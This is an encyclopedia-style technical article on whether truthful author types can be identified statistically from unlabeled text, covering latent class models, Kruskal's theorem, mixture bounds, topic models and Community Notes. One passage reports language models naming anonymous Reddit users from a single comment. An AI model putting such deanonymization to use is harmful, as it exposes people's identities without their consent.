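# Identifying truthful authors from unlabeled text

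## What it means to identify an author type

Identifying truthful authors from unlabeled text is a problem in statistics and machine learning. A large body of text contains claims by many authors, some usually right and others often wrong, and nobody has marked which claims are true. The question is whether enough of this text can determine which authors to believe. Statisticians have worked on closely related problems for decades, for instance in medical diagnosis and biological classification, where they sort cases into groups that no one observes directly. The problem also applies to large language models, which learn to predict the next word of text that comes largely from the internet and mixes accurate and misleading statements. How far this training separates the two is an open question.

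### Authors, types and claims

An author type is a class of authors who share the same tendencies in what they assert. To make this precise, we can describe a process that could have produced the text. Suppose a population of authors answers a fixed list of yes/no questions, each with one true answer. Every author has a hidden type, and each type makes up a fixed share of the population. In the simplest version, all authors of a type say "yes" to a given question with the same probability. The process draws each author's type according to the population shares, then draws the author's answers using that type's probabilities. The resulting corpus records which author gave which answer, but not the authors' types or the true answers.

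In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) assume that a process of this kind produces the training text of language models. In their account, each source, such as a broadcaster or a public health agency, has its own beliefs and style, and the sources that tend to be truthful form a cluster. They also built artificial corpora of arithmetic equations on this pattern. Each artificial author had its own probability of using the correct meaning of each operator. These probabilities lay between 0.8 and 1 in the truthful group and between 0 and 0.2 in the untruthful group. Members of a group were therefore similar but not identical, which is a looser and more realistic condition than a single shared probability.

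As a running example, suppose half the authors say "yes" to each question with probability 0.9, and the other half say "yes" with probability 0.5. An observer sees only the answers and wants to recover the share of authors who are of the first type and each type's probability of saying "yes".

A type's accuracy depends on the true answers as well as its yes-rate. The first type says "yes" nine times in ten, so it is right 90% of the time if every true answer is "yes", but only 10% of the time if every true answer is "no". In the second case the coin-tossers are more accurate, because they are right half the time.

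### Mixtures and latent classes

A finite mixture is a distribution produced by drawing one of a fixed number of types, or components, and then drawing data from that type. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) studies mixtures in which observations arrive in groups, and all observations in a group come from the same component. Statements by one author form such a group. The observer needs to know only that the statements came from the same author, not what type the author is.

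A latent class model is a finite mixture with one further property: several observed answers are independent of each other once the hidden type is fixed. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, give the general form. With r types and m questions, the probability that a randomly drawn author gives the answers x₁, …, xₘ is

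P(x₁, …, xₘ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ₁(x₁) · fᵢ₂(x₂) · … · fᵢₘ(xₘ),

where the sum runs over the r types, wᵢ is the share of type i, and fᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that an author of type i gives answer x to question j. In the running example r is 2, both shares are 0.5, and the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for one type and 0.5 for the other on every question.

The multiplication inside the sum expresses conditional independence, the assumption that, given the hidden type, one answer carries no information about another. Answers can still be related across the whole population. In the running example, 70 percent of authors say "yes" to the first question. Those who do are more likely than average to belong to the 0.9 type, and this alone raises their chance of saying "yes" to the second question from 0.70 to about 0.76.

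This is a strong assumption about people. It fails if authors who accept one false claim about vaccines are more likely than others of their type to accept another. The process above also draws each author independently, which rules out authors copying each other.

### Identifiability

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observed data. Here the parameters are the share of authors in each type and each type's answer probabilities. The definition assumes that the observer knows this distribution exactly, as if from an unlimited supply of authors.

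No mixture of two or more types meets this standard if it is taken literally, because swapping the names "type 1" and "type 2" leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. This is called label swapping, and r types can be labeled in r! ways. Allman and colleagues treat a model as identifiable if renaming is the only ambiguity left, and they note that this is largely enough for practical use. It is enough for a biologist who wants to know how many kinds of bacteria a sample holds and how they differ, but a reader who wants to know which group of authors to believe also needs the correct name for each group.

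Identifiability can also fail for a different reason at isolated parameter values. If two types answer every question with the same probabilities, one type's share can grow and the other's shrink by the same amount without affecting the data. A model is generically identifiable if the parameter values where identifiability fails form a set of measure zero, meaning that parameters picked at random from a continuous range would land in it with probability zero. Allman and colleagues argue that generic identifiability is generally sufficient for data analysis, and note that scientists used mixtures of yes/no variables for decades even though these models are not strictly identifiable.

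The parameters of real author types may not be random. For example, two communities that take their opinions from the same newspaper may have exactly equal answer probabilities. Types that are nearly identical are identifiable in principle, but telling them apart takes a great many authors. Allman and colleagues also assume throughout that the number of types is known in advance, but it is not known for a corpus of web text.

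### One statement per author

The simplest failure occurs when each author makes only one yes/no statement. The data then consist of a single number, the overall frequency of "yes", which is the average of the types' yes-rates weighted by their shares. In the running example it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, but many other populations produce the same number.

| First type | Second type | Frequency of "yes" |
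|---|---|---|
| 50% of authors, yes-rate 0.9 | 50% of authors, yes-rate 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 50% of authors, yes-rate 1.0 | 50% of authors, yes-rate 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 75% of authors, yes-rate 0.9 | 25% of authors, yes-rate 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 70% of authors, yes-rate 1.0 | 30% of authors, yes-rate 0 | 0.7 |
| all authors, yes-rate 0.7 | none | 0.7 |

*Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) gives the general rule behind the second row. If two types are equally common, raising one type's yes-rate and lowering the other's by the same amount does not change the mixture. A population with no types is indistinguishable from one split between people who always say "yes" and people who always say "no".

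More authors do not help, since they only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise. More questions do not help either while each author answers only one, because each new question adds one observed frequency but also one unknown yes-rate for each type. The frequency is informative only if everyone says "yes" or everyone says "no", since every type must then always give that answer.

In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) generalize the same limit to any number of statements. They treat each member of a population as a coin with its own unknown bias and observe t tosses of every coin. The distribution of the results depends on the biases only through their first t moments, that is, the average bias, the average squared bias, and so on up to the t-th power. With one toss per coin, it depends only on the average bias. The solution is to observe several statements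 by the same author. In the setting of Vandermeulen and Scott, 2r − 1 statements per author always suffice for r types, and fewer are often enough by a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Kruskal.

### Identification, estimation and learning

More data would not fix the failure with one statement, which is why identification is kept separate from estimation. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans split inference into two steps: from the observations to their joint distribution, and from that distribution to the parameters that describe behavior. The second step is the identification problem. *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes statistical inference as "how" to learn from data and identification as "what" one can learn from it. Identification comes first logically, because no estimator converges on a parameter that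 the distribution does not determine.

Both limits appear in one formula from Tian and colleagues. They measure the error of an estimated population of coins by how far, on average, one must shift the estimated biases to turn them into the true ones. With n coins and t tosses each, their method achieves an error of at most about

3.14/t + C · 3ᵗ · t · ln t / √n,

where C depends only on how much confidence one demands. (The formula is for large t; for a single toss the second term still shrinks with the square root of n.) The second term is the cost of estimation, and it goes to zero as the number of coins grows. The first term does not. For any fixed t there are populations on which every method errs by more than 1/(4t), however many coins it sees. For authors who make one statement each, that is an error of a quarter on a scale from 0 to 1. These bounds hold for arbitrary populations. The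 assumption that authors fall into a few types is what can remove the first term, once each author has made enough statements. The assumption does a great deal of work, then, and the conclusions are only as good as it is.

Whether a training method learns the parameters is a separate question from whether the data determine them. A method can miss parameters that the data determine, because its search stops at a poor solution or because its objective never requires them. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) shows that the second reason is a real possibility for language models. Models with almost identical predicted distributions, and therefore equivalent test scores, can still behave very differently, for example when they must extend a rule beyond the cases seen in training. So a good score at next-word prediction does not by itself show that a model represents author types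 internally, even where the text identifies them.

### Accuracy and sincerity

In ordinary speech, "truthful" can describe a person whose statements are true or a person who says what they believe. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (1994) separates the two in *Against Gullibility*, an essay on when a hearer may trust a speaker. She calls a speaker trustworthy about a particular utterance if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent on the subject, so that a sincere assertion from them would be true. Either condition can fail alone. An honest speaker can be mistaken, and a would-be liar with a false belief can say something true by accident.

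A review of Bernard Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example of the first kind. Someone sincerely warns that a bear is coming when it is actually an enemy in a bear suit, so the warning is false but still useful.

Recent work on AI systems formalizes the same distinction. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the state of the world, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. The two coincide for an agent with enough capability and information, because its best guesses are always correct. A false answer from such an agent would be evidence of dishonesty, whereas an ordinary author's false statement may be an honest mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) likewise measures a language model's honesty by comparing its statements with its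 beliefs, and its accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts.

Either measurement needs access to beliefs, and a corpus contains only assertions. Suppose an author's belief about a yes/no question is right with probability c. The author states that belief with probability s and states the opposite otherwise, whether or not the belief is right. The statement is then true with probability

cs + (1 − c)(1 − s).

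The second product represents Fricker's lucky liar. Exchanging c and s leaves the result unchanged, so an honest author who is mistaken one time in ten and a perfectly informed author who lies one time in ten both make true statements 90 percent of the time. A complete record of which statements were true would not tell them apart. Other evidence might, such as a private letter that contradicts a public statement. Fricker observes that in conversation, tone and manner often reveal insincerity, while honest error is harder to detect. In written text, error is easier to detect than insincerity, because readers can check the claim but cannot hear the author's voice. A similar difficulty arises with AI systems whose internal assessments researchers cannot read. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" in such cases.

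A reliable type, also called a truthful type here, is one whose assertions are usually true in fact, whether or not its authors are sincere. Joshi and colleagues use a more practical standard and count text as truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept. The two standards differ wherever the experts are wrong, so a method that succeeds by the practical standard may have found the expert consensus instead of the truth.

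### Three questions

The problem divides into parts that need different evidence. One part is whether the types can be separated, meaning whether the distribution of the text determines how many authors belong to each type and how each type answers. In the running example, separating the types would mean recovering the 0.9, the 0.5 and the equal shares, up to the names of the types.

Learning the shares and answer probabilities of the types does not reveal which type is truthful, because the true answers do not appear in the formula for the latent class model. These quantities completely determine the distribution of the text, and an observer could learn all of them without learning which answers are true. Naming the truthful type therefore requires an assumption that connects the types to the truth. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives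 an example. In that work, the hidden class belongs to the case being judged, and a language model makes several yes-or-no judgments of each case. Three judgments per case are enough to separate the two classes, but a reversed solution, with the classes exchanged and the error rates altered to match, fits equally well. The method excludes the reversed solution by assuming that the two error rates add up to less than one, which roughly means that the judge returns "yes" more often when "yes" is correct than when "no" is correct. This assumption is plausible for many judges, but it does not come from the data.

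The remaining question is whether a language model trained only to predict the next word arrives at either result. Tracking truthfulness could at least help it make better predictions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes an artificial corpus in which each sequence contains two claims and a single hidden variable determines whether the sequence is true or corrupted. This setup imitates speakers who are consistently more or less truthful. A model that infers the variable from the first claim predicts the second one better, which lowers its training error. Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis holds that language models similarly infer whether real text comes from a truthful or untruthful cluster of sources.

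## Separating types when several statements share an author

An author keeps the same type from one statement to the next, so several statements by one author provide more information than single statements do. In the running example, an author of the 0.9 type says "yes" to two questions with probability 0.81, and an author of the 0.5 type does so with probability 0.25. The frequency of double "yes" answers is therefore 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53. If every author had the same yes-rate of 0.7, it would be 0.49. Two statements per author are enough to detect that authors differ, but not to determine the types or their shares of the population. For example, a population with 80 percent of authors at a yes-rate of 0.8 and 20 percent at 0.3 has the same frequencies of single "yes" answers (0.7) and double "yes" answers (0.53) as the running example. Distinguishing the two populations requires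 a third statement per author.

| Frequency of "yes" | 50% at 0.9, 50% at 0.5 | 80% at 0.8, 20% at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| to one given question | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| to two given questions | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| to three given questions | 0.427 | 0.415 |

The difference of 0.012 is small, but the rest of the distribution differs too. Authors who say "yes" exactly once in three answers make up 20.1 percent of the first population and 16.5 percent of the second. An observer who knew that the real population was one of these two could identify it about 95 percent of the time from the answers of about 800 authors.

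### Solving the running example

The three frequencies also determine the parameters directly. Call them m₁, m₂ and m₃. They are the population averages of the yes-rate, its square and its cube. If the two unknown rates have sum s and product p, each rate x satisfies x² = sx − p. Averaging this equation over authors gives m₂ = s·m₁ − p. Multiplying it by x first and then averaging gives m₃ = s·m₂ − p·m₁. Solving the two equations gives

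s = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = (0.427 − 0.371) / (0.53 − 0.49) = 1.4,

p = s·m₁ − m₂ = 0.98 − 0.53 = 0.45.

The two numbers with sum 1.4 and product 0.45 are 0.9 and 0.5. The average then gives the share of the first type, (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. With 0.415 in place of 0.427, the same steps give a sum of 1.1, a product of 0.24, and rates of 0.8 and 0.3.

This is the two-type case of a method that *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) traces back two centuries to Prony. For r types, the quadratic becomes a polynomial of degree r, and the method uses the first 2r − 1 frequencies, as many as there are unknowns (r rates and r − 1 free shares).

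### Why two answers fail and three suffice

The calculation above relies on each type having the same yes-rate on every question. But a real author may be careful about medicine and careless about history. A theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1977 covers the more general case where a type's probabilities vary between questions and a question may have more than two possible answers.

Answers to two questions are not enough to determine the types uniquely. The data form a table whose rows are the answers to the first question and whose columns are the answers to the second. A latent class model writes this table as a sum of r simpler tables, one for each type. For two yes/no questions, the table has three free entries, but two types have five unknowns: a share and four yes-rates. Questions with more possible answers do not solve the problem, because a matrix of rank two or more can be split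 into such a sum in many ways. Allman and colleagues credit Kruskal with observing that two-way tables have no unique decomposition once there are two or more types.

A third question divides the authors by their answer to it and so provides a second table to compare with the first. Both tables come from the same types in different proportions. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, builds a short proof on this fact. In the running example, the table of the first two answers is T for all authors, and Y for those who also said "yes" to the third question:

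T = [0.53, 0.17; 0.17, 0.13],  Y = [0.427, 0.103; 0.103, 0.067],

Y·T⁻¹ = [0.95, −0.45; 0.05, 0.45].

(A semicolon separates the rows.) The eigenvectors of the last matrix are the directions that it scales without turning, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, which are the types' yes-rates on the third question. The eigenvectors, normalized to sum to one, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), which are the types' probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the first question. The same computation works when the rates differ between questions. The answer is unique as long as the two eigenvalues differ, which means the types must have different yes-rates on the third question.

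Kruskal's condition extends this to cases where the tables cannot be inverted. For each of three questions, write down a matrix with one row per type, listing that type's answer probabilities. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If every type has a positive share and the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

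I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2,

then the distribution of the answers determines all shares and probabilities, up to label swapping. For two types the right-hand side is 6. Each matrix has only two rows, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2, and all three questions must distinguish the types. If the types answer one question identically, the rank of its matrix falls to 1 and the condition fails.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but, as Rhodes notes, not necessary in general. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) derives a broader criterion that includes it as a special case.

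### How many statements each author must make

A single yes/no question has a Kruskal rank of at most 2, so three of them can separate only two types. Allman and colleagues get around this by bundling questions. Two yes/no questions together have four possible joint answers, and three have eight. Four types require a rank total of 10. Two bundles of two questions contribute up to 4 each and a fifth question contributes 2, which is just enough. In general, r types are generically identifiable, up to label swapping, from

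2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

yes/no answers per author, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 21 answers are enough for a thousand types.

Counting unknowns can understate how many answers are needed. Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman with three types and four yes/no questions. The model has 14 parameters and the distribution of the four answers has 15 free entries, so by this count four answers should be enough. But the possible distributions fill only 13 dimensions, and infinitely many parameter settings lead to the same data. The formula gives five answers for this case, which is the true minimum.

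"Generically" excludes special parameter values, such as those where each type has its own rate of "yes" answers that is the same for every question. Only the number of "yes" answers is then informative. *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2016) gives exact bounds for this kind of data, where all statements in a group are independent draws from one distribution. For r types, 2r − 1 draws per group are always enough to identify the mixture. With 2r − 2 draws, some mixtures are not identifiable, as the table at the start of this section illustrates for r = 2. Separating a thousand types may therefore take 1,999 draws per group in the worst case, compared with 21 answers to different questions in the typical case.

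Some assumptions about the types reduce the number of draws needed. If the types' distributions are linearly independent, three draws suffice for any number of types. Yes/no draws allow at most two linearly independent distributions, so this result is useful only for richer statements, such as a choice among many words. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) covers the cases in between. If there are r types and every k of them have linearly independent distributions, (2r − 1)/(k − 1) draws are enough, and no smaller number works for all such mixtures.

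| Assumption about the types | Statements per author | For 10 types |
|---|---|---|
| none, but all draws from one distribution | 2r − 1 | 19 |
| every k types linearly independent | (2r − 1)/(k − 1), rounded up | 5 if k = 5 |
| all types linearly independent | 3 | 3 |
| types jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 |
| different yes/no questions, generic probabilities | 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 | 9 |

Joint irreducibility is the strongest of these assumptions. It holds if a weighted sum of the types' distributions is a valid probability distribution only when no weight is negative. The running example violates it because 1.2 times the first type's distribution minus 0.2 times the second's is a valid distribution, with a yes-rate of 0.98. With yes/no answers, only a type that always says "yes" and a type that always says "no" are jointly irreducible. With richer statements, the assumption holds whenever each type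 has an anchor word, a statement that no other type makes. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020) points out that it can also hold without anchor words. The paper's algorithm recovers jointly irreducible mixtures from pairs of observations if the number of types is known.

Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, note that irreducibility in general cannot be tested from unlabeled mixtures alone. They rely mainly on independence, which an observer can test on held-out data. Their method uses several populations that contain the same types in different proportions. Suppose one forum has equal numbers of 0.9 and 0.5 authors, and another has 80 percent of the first type. Subtracting two thirds of the first forum's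 distribution from five thirds of the second's leaves only the 0.9 type. The observer can find these weights without knowing the proportions, because two statements by the same author become independent exactly when a single type remains. Two statements per author are then enough, even though neither forum alone would be identifiable from two.

### What counts as a group in text

These theorems apply to any collection of statements that share a hidden type and are otherwise independent. The most direct way to form such a collection is to group statements by the author's name or username, but this works only if the author keeps one type throughout. An account shared by several people fails this condition, as does a chemist who is reliable on chemistry and unreliable on politics, unless the types have separate probabilities for each subject.

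Grouping by website yields many more statements per group, but the types can then describe sites instead of writers. Suppose there are two types of writer, with yes-rates of 0.9 and 0.5. The 0.9 type makes up 75 percent of the writers on some sites and 25 percent on the others, and each statement on a site comes from a different writer. The method then recovers the sites' yes-rates, 0.8 and 0.6, instead of the writers' rates. For a newspaper with a firm editorial policy, the site's reliability may be the more useful quantity.

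In topic modeling, a group is usually a document, and each word is one draw. Vandermeulen and Scott observed in their earlier paper that groups can be small, for instance because tweets have a character limit. A document is also a poor source of independent claims, because an article often supports one false claim with another.

When the author's name is missing, the style of the text can partly replace it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. When it reported at least 25 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time. Accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing the model had probably seen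 in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2 percent of texts by authors it rated as completely unfamiliar. A model could therefore, in principle, group the statements of prolific authors without any labels. Authors who write little would stay ungrouped, and they also have too few statements for the theorems above.

### When the number of types is unknown

All of these bounds take the number of types as given, and some limit on that number is unavoidable. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) points out that 2ⁿ types can reproduce any distribution of n yes/no answers, because each possible sequence of answers can have its own type.

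Even a small model can fit a population that has no types. If authors' yes-rates are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, the first three frequencies are 0.70, 0.52 and 0.406. From these, the formulas above give two equally common types with yes-rates of about 0.87 and 0.53. The fit to three statements per author is perfect, but the types are an artifact of assuming that there are two.

More statements per author expose such errors. Vandermeulen and Scott distinguish a mixture that is the simplest explanation of the data from one that is the only explanation. Ruling out all other mixtures, whatever their number of types, takes 2r draws instead of 2r − 1. In the running example, a population with 32 percent of authors at 0.95, 36 percent at 0.7 and 32 percent at 0.45 matches all three frequencies exactly. The fourth frequency differs slightly, at 0.3593 for the two types and 0.3602 for the three.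 Four draws are enough to rule out all other mixtures when the types are linearly independent, and two are enough when they are jointly irreducible.

This guarantee requires that authors of one type follow exactly the same distribution, and small departures from that assumption matter. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) study the standard Bayesian approach, which puts a prior on the number of components and updates it from the data. They prove that if the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow. If the analyst sets an upper limit, the estimate typically settles at that limit. In gene expression data, they likewise found that larger samples led to larger estimates.

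Their theorem applies to Gaussian mixtures and similar models. A fixed list of yes/no questions does not satisfy its conditions, but the same mechanism applies. For example, the truthful authors in the artificial corpora of Joshi and colleagues were similar but not identical. Given enough statements, a model that allows one exact rate per type would split these authors into several types because that fits them better. The estimated number of types depends partly on the amount of data, so it should not be read as a count of real communities.

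### When types nearly coincide

The denominator in the formula for s, m₂ − m₁², is the variance of the yes-rate across authors, which is 0.04 in the running example. An error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the estimated sum of the two rates by 0.025, which is tolerable. If the rates were 0.72 and 0.68, the variance would be 0.0004 and the same error would change the estimate by 2.5, even though the sum of two probabilities cannot exceed 2.

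The difficulty grows quickly with the number of types. Gordon and colleagues measure how close the types are by ζ, the smallest difference between any two types' yes-rates on any of the questions used. To recover k types, their algorithm needs a number of authors that grows as 1/ζ raised to a power proportional to k. They also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form, so no method can avoid this growth. Many similar communities are therefore much harder to separate than a few distinct ones, even with a corpus of billions of pages.

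Other mixtures are even harder to recover. *Sharp minimax rates and adaptive estimation of latent proportions* (2026) analyzes a model for pairs of event counts whose hidden distribution is identifiable, and shows that the best possible error in estimating one feature of that distribution shrinks only logarithmically as the sample grows. In such cases, a close fit to the data is weak evidence that the estimated hidden structure is right. *Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2020) likewise treats recovering the sources as harder than producing a model with similar statistics.

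### Classes that track something other than reliability

The theorems recover whatever hidden variable makes an author's statements depend on each other. That variable could be reliability, but it could also be political views, subject matter or writing style, which may have a larger effect.

Suppose the true answer to each of four factual questions is "yes". The left welcomes two of these answers and the right welcomes the other two. Left-wing authors say "yes" with probability 0.9 to each question in the first pair and 0.1 to each in the second, and right-wing authors do the reverse. The answers separate the two types almost perfectly. But both types are right half the time on average, so an author's type gives no information about their overall accuracy.

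Reliability may also affect the answers too weakly to show. Suppose ideology raises or lowers an author's yes-rate by 0.3 and reliability raises or lowers it by 0.1, and that the two traits are unrelated and each splits the authors evenly. Ideology then contributes 0.09 to the covariance between two answers, and reliability contributes 0.01. A model limited to two types will divide the authors mainly by ideology. The population has four types, and by the general bound, separating them by rate alone would take seven statements per author. An observer would need that separation to compare careful and careless authors who hold the same views.

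Topic modeling uses the same mathematics and finds topics. When Ritchie and colleagues ran their method on pairs of words from tweets, the hidden classes were subjects of conversation. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, truth in natural text is entangled with style, topic and the frequency of claims, so a feature that appears to track truth may track one of these instead. The paper uses an artificial corpus for this reason.

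The largest real-world example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes correcting posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The system places raters and notes along an axis so that raters with similar judgments are close together. The axis is a continuous scale instead of a set of classes, but it too comes from patterns of agreement alone. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two axes. The first was left/right politics, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second axis improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model, while a third added little.

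A second dimension of this kind could reflect only the subjects of the notes. Andreou and Sirivianos tested that by fitting the model without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, and the second dimension still predicted how people rated those notes. This rules out subject matter as the explanation but does not prove that the dimension is institutional trust. Neither dimension measures the accuracy of raters or notes. In an earlier fit with one dimension, a note's position did not distinguish notes that X had published from those it had rejected, but a separate term for each note's general helpfulness did so almost perfectly. X's publication rule uses that term, so the result confirms that the refit resembles X's model but is little evidence of whether the published notes are true.

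*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratings do not determine this separate term, so it may not measure quality with ideology removed. In the paper's model, a reviewer's rating equals the note's quality plus the product of the reviewer's ideology and the note's leaning. For example, note A might have quality 0.8 and leaning −1, and note B quality 0.6 and leaning +1. Subtracting 1 from every reviewer's ideology and adding each note's leaning to its quality leaves every rating unchanged, but the qualities become −0.2 for A and 1.6 for B, which reverses their ranking. As with two answers per author, the data form a matrix that can be factored in more than one way.

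Software for this model still returns one ranking, because it favors solutions with small parameters. Gamba and colleagues prove that this bias sets the neutral point partway toward the average reviewer's ideology. If a note's quality is unrelated to its leaning, the ranking is correct only when the average reviewer is actually neutral. In their example, the three reviewers have ideologies of −0.5, 0 and 2, so the average is 0.5 and the software ranks the worse note first.

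## Documents that mix several authors

The results above assume that every statement in a group comes from the same type of author, but many documents mix statements from different types. A news article quotes politicians and scientists, a website reprints agency reports next to its own, and dozens of people edit the same encyclopedia page. If nothing marks who contributed which sentence, an observer sees only the combined text.

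The standard description of blended documents is the topic model, which statisticians use to find subjects such as politics or finance in a collection of texts. Each document has its own mix of topics, and each topic has its own distribution over words. Here author types replace topics, and whole statements replace words. The theorems are about topics, so the conclusions below about reliable authors are inferences from them.

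### The model as a matrix product

Let a(s, k) be the probability that a statement by type k is the statement s, and let w(k, d) be the share of document d that comes from type k. A randomly chosen statement in document d is then s with probability

p(s, d) = Σₖ a(s, k) · w(k, d),

or P = AW in matrix form. No entry of these matrices is negative, and every column sums to one. Splitting P into two such factors is a nonnegative matrix factorization. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) proves that this kind of topic model has a unique solution exactly when the matching factorization does, so theorems about one apply to the other.

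The model does not use the order of statements. It also assumes that a type makes the same statements with the same probabilities in every document. This assumption is less plausible for quotations, because a journalist who quotes a politician to rebut her will pick her worst claims.

### Partly right or purely false

Suppose a reliable type R asserts only truths. An unreliable type U asserts truths 60 percent of the time, in the same proportions as R, and falsehoods 40 percent of the time. If F stands for the distribution of the falsehoods alone, then U = 0.6 R + 0.4 F. A document that comes half from R and half from U has the distribution

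0.5 R + 0.5 (0.6 R + 0.4 F) = 0.8 R + 0.2 F.

The right-hand side also describes a document that comes 80 percent from R and 20 percent from authors who assert only falsehoods. The same rewriting works for every document at once, so the data do not distinguish a partly right author from a purely false one mixed with more reliable text.

| Falsehoods in the document | Share of U, if the types are R and U | Share of F, if the types are R and F |
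|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% |

In the half-and-half document, the unreliable type supplies 37.5 percent of the true statements on the R/U reading and none on the R/F reading. Both readings put the documents in the same order, so an observer can tell which documents draw more on the unreliable type without knowing how unreliable it is. If each document had a single author, three statements per author would be enough to determine which reading is correct, since R and U are linearly independent.

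In general, any invertible matrix B turns the solution AW into another one, (AB)(B⁻¹W), as long as the new factors are valid probabilities. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe the remaining freedom geometrically. With two types, the documents in this example lie on a line segment from 0 to 100 percent false, and the types must lie on either side of all the documents. If the documents range from 5 to 30 percent false, the reliable type's error rate can be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent and the unreliable type's from 30 to 100 percent. The solution is unique only if one document is entirely true and another entirely false.

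Gillis and Rajkó also prove that a type is never identifiable if it makes every statement that some other type makes. This rules out U, which says everything R says. R can still be identifiable on its own if at least one document comes from R alone and the other types have linearly independent distributions over the statements that R never makes. An observer can check both conditions on any one solution, and so may be able to recover what reliable authors say even where the unreliable types remain ambiguous.

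Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2022) show in *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms for Text Analysis* that more documents need not narrow the range of solutions. Bayesian software still returns a single answer, but the analyst's prior assumptions partly determine it, even in large samples. How much this matters depends on the question. In a standard analysis of Federal Reserve meeting transcripts, a measure of the discussion's concentration changed by 31 percent after the Fed decided to publish the transcripts. Across all the priors that Ke et al. considered, the estimated change ranged from 23 to 32 percent.

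### Anchor words

The most common way to get a unique answer is to assume that each topic has an anchor word of its own, an assumption known more generally as separability. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (Ke, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gives "gunshot" as a plausible anchor for crime news and "Nasdaq" for finance. An anchor word's frequency across documents is proportional to its topic's share, and every other word follows a weighted average of the anchors' patterns. An algorithm can therefore look for the words with the most extreme patterns, infer the topic shares from them, and then fit the remaining word probabilities.

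A falsehood can anchor the unreliable type if reliable authors never state it. A popular misconception does not qualify if doctors repeat it as well as quacks. Truths that everyone states cannot anchor any type, and in the example R has no anchor.

An algorithm would not detect the missing anchor. Suppose one document draws 25 percent of its statements from U and another draws 75 percent. Falsehoods make up 10 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second, while truths make up 90 and 70 percent. These two patterns are the most extreme, so the algorithm treats the truths as anchors of the reliable type. It returns R and F, which puts the unreliable type's error rate at 100 percent instead of 40.

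The fit would not reveal the problem either. Freyaldenhoven, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Testability of the Anchor-Words Assumption in Topic Models*, prove that with two topics a solution with anchor words always exists. With three or more topics, the data can contradict the assumption, and they developed a statistical test for this. When they applied it to two parts of the Federal Reserve transcripts, the test rejected the assumption for the discussions of monetary policy strategy but not for those of economic conditions. An analyst who divides authors into only two groups, reliable and unreliable, cannot use such a test.

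### The smallest shape that fits

Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models*, point out that real topics often share keywords, which violates separability. Their method relies on the documents instead. With three types, the shares in a document correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure types. Many triangles may enclose the same documents, and the method picks the smallest. With more types, it minimizes the volume of the corresponding higher-dimensional shape.

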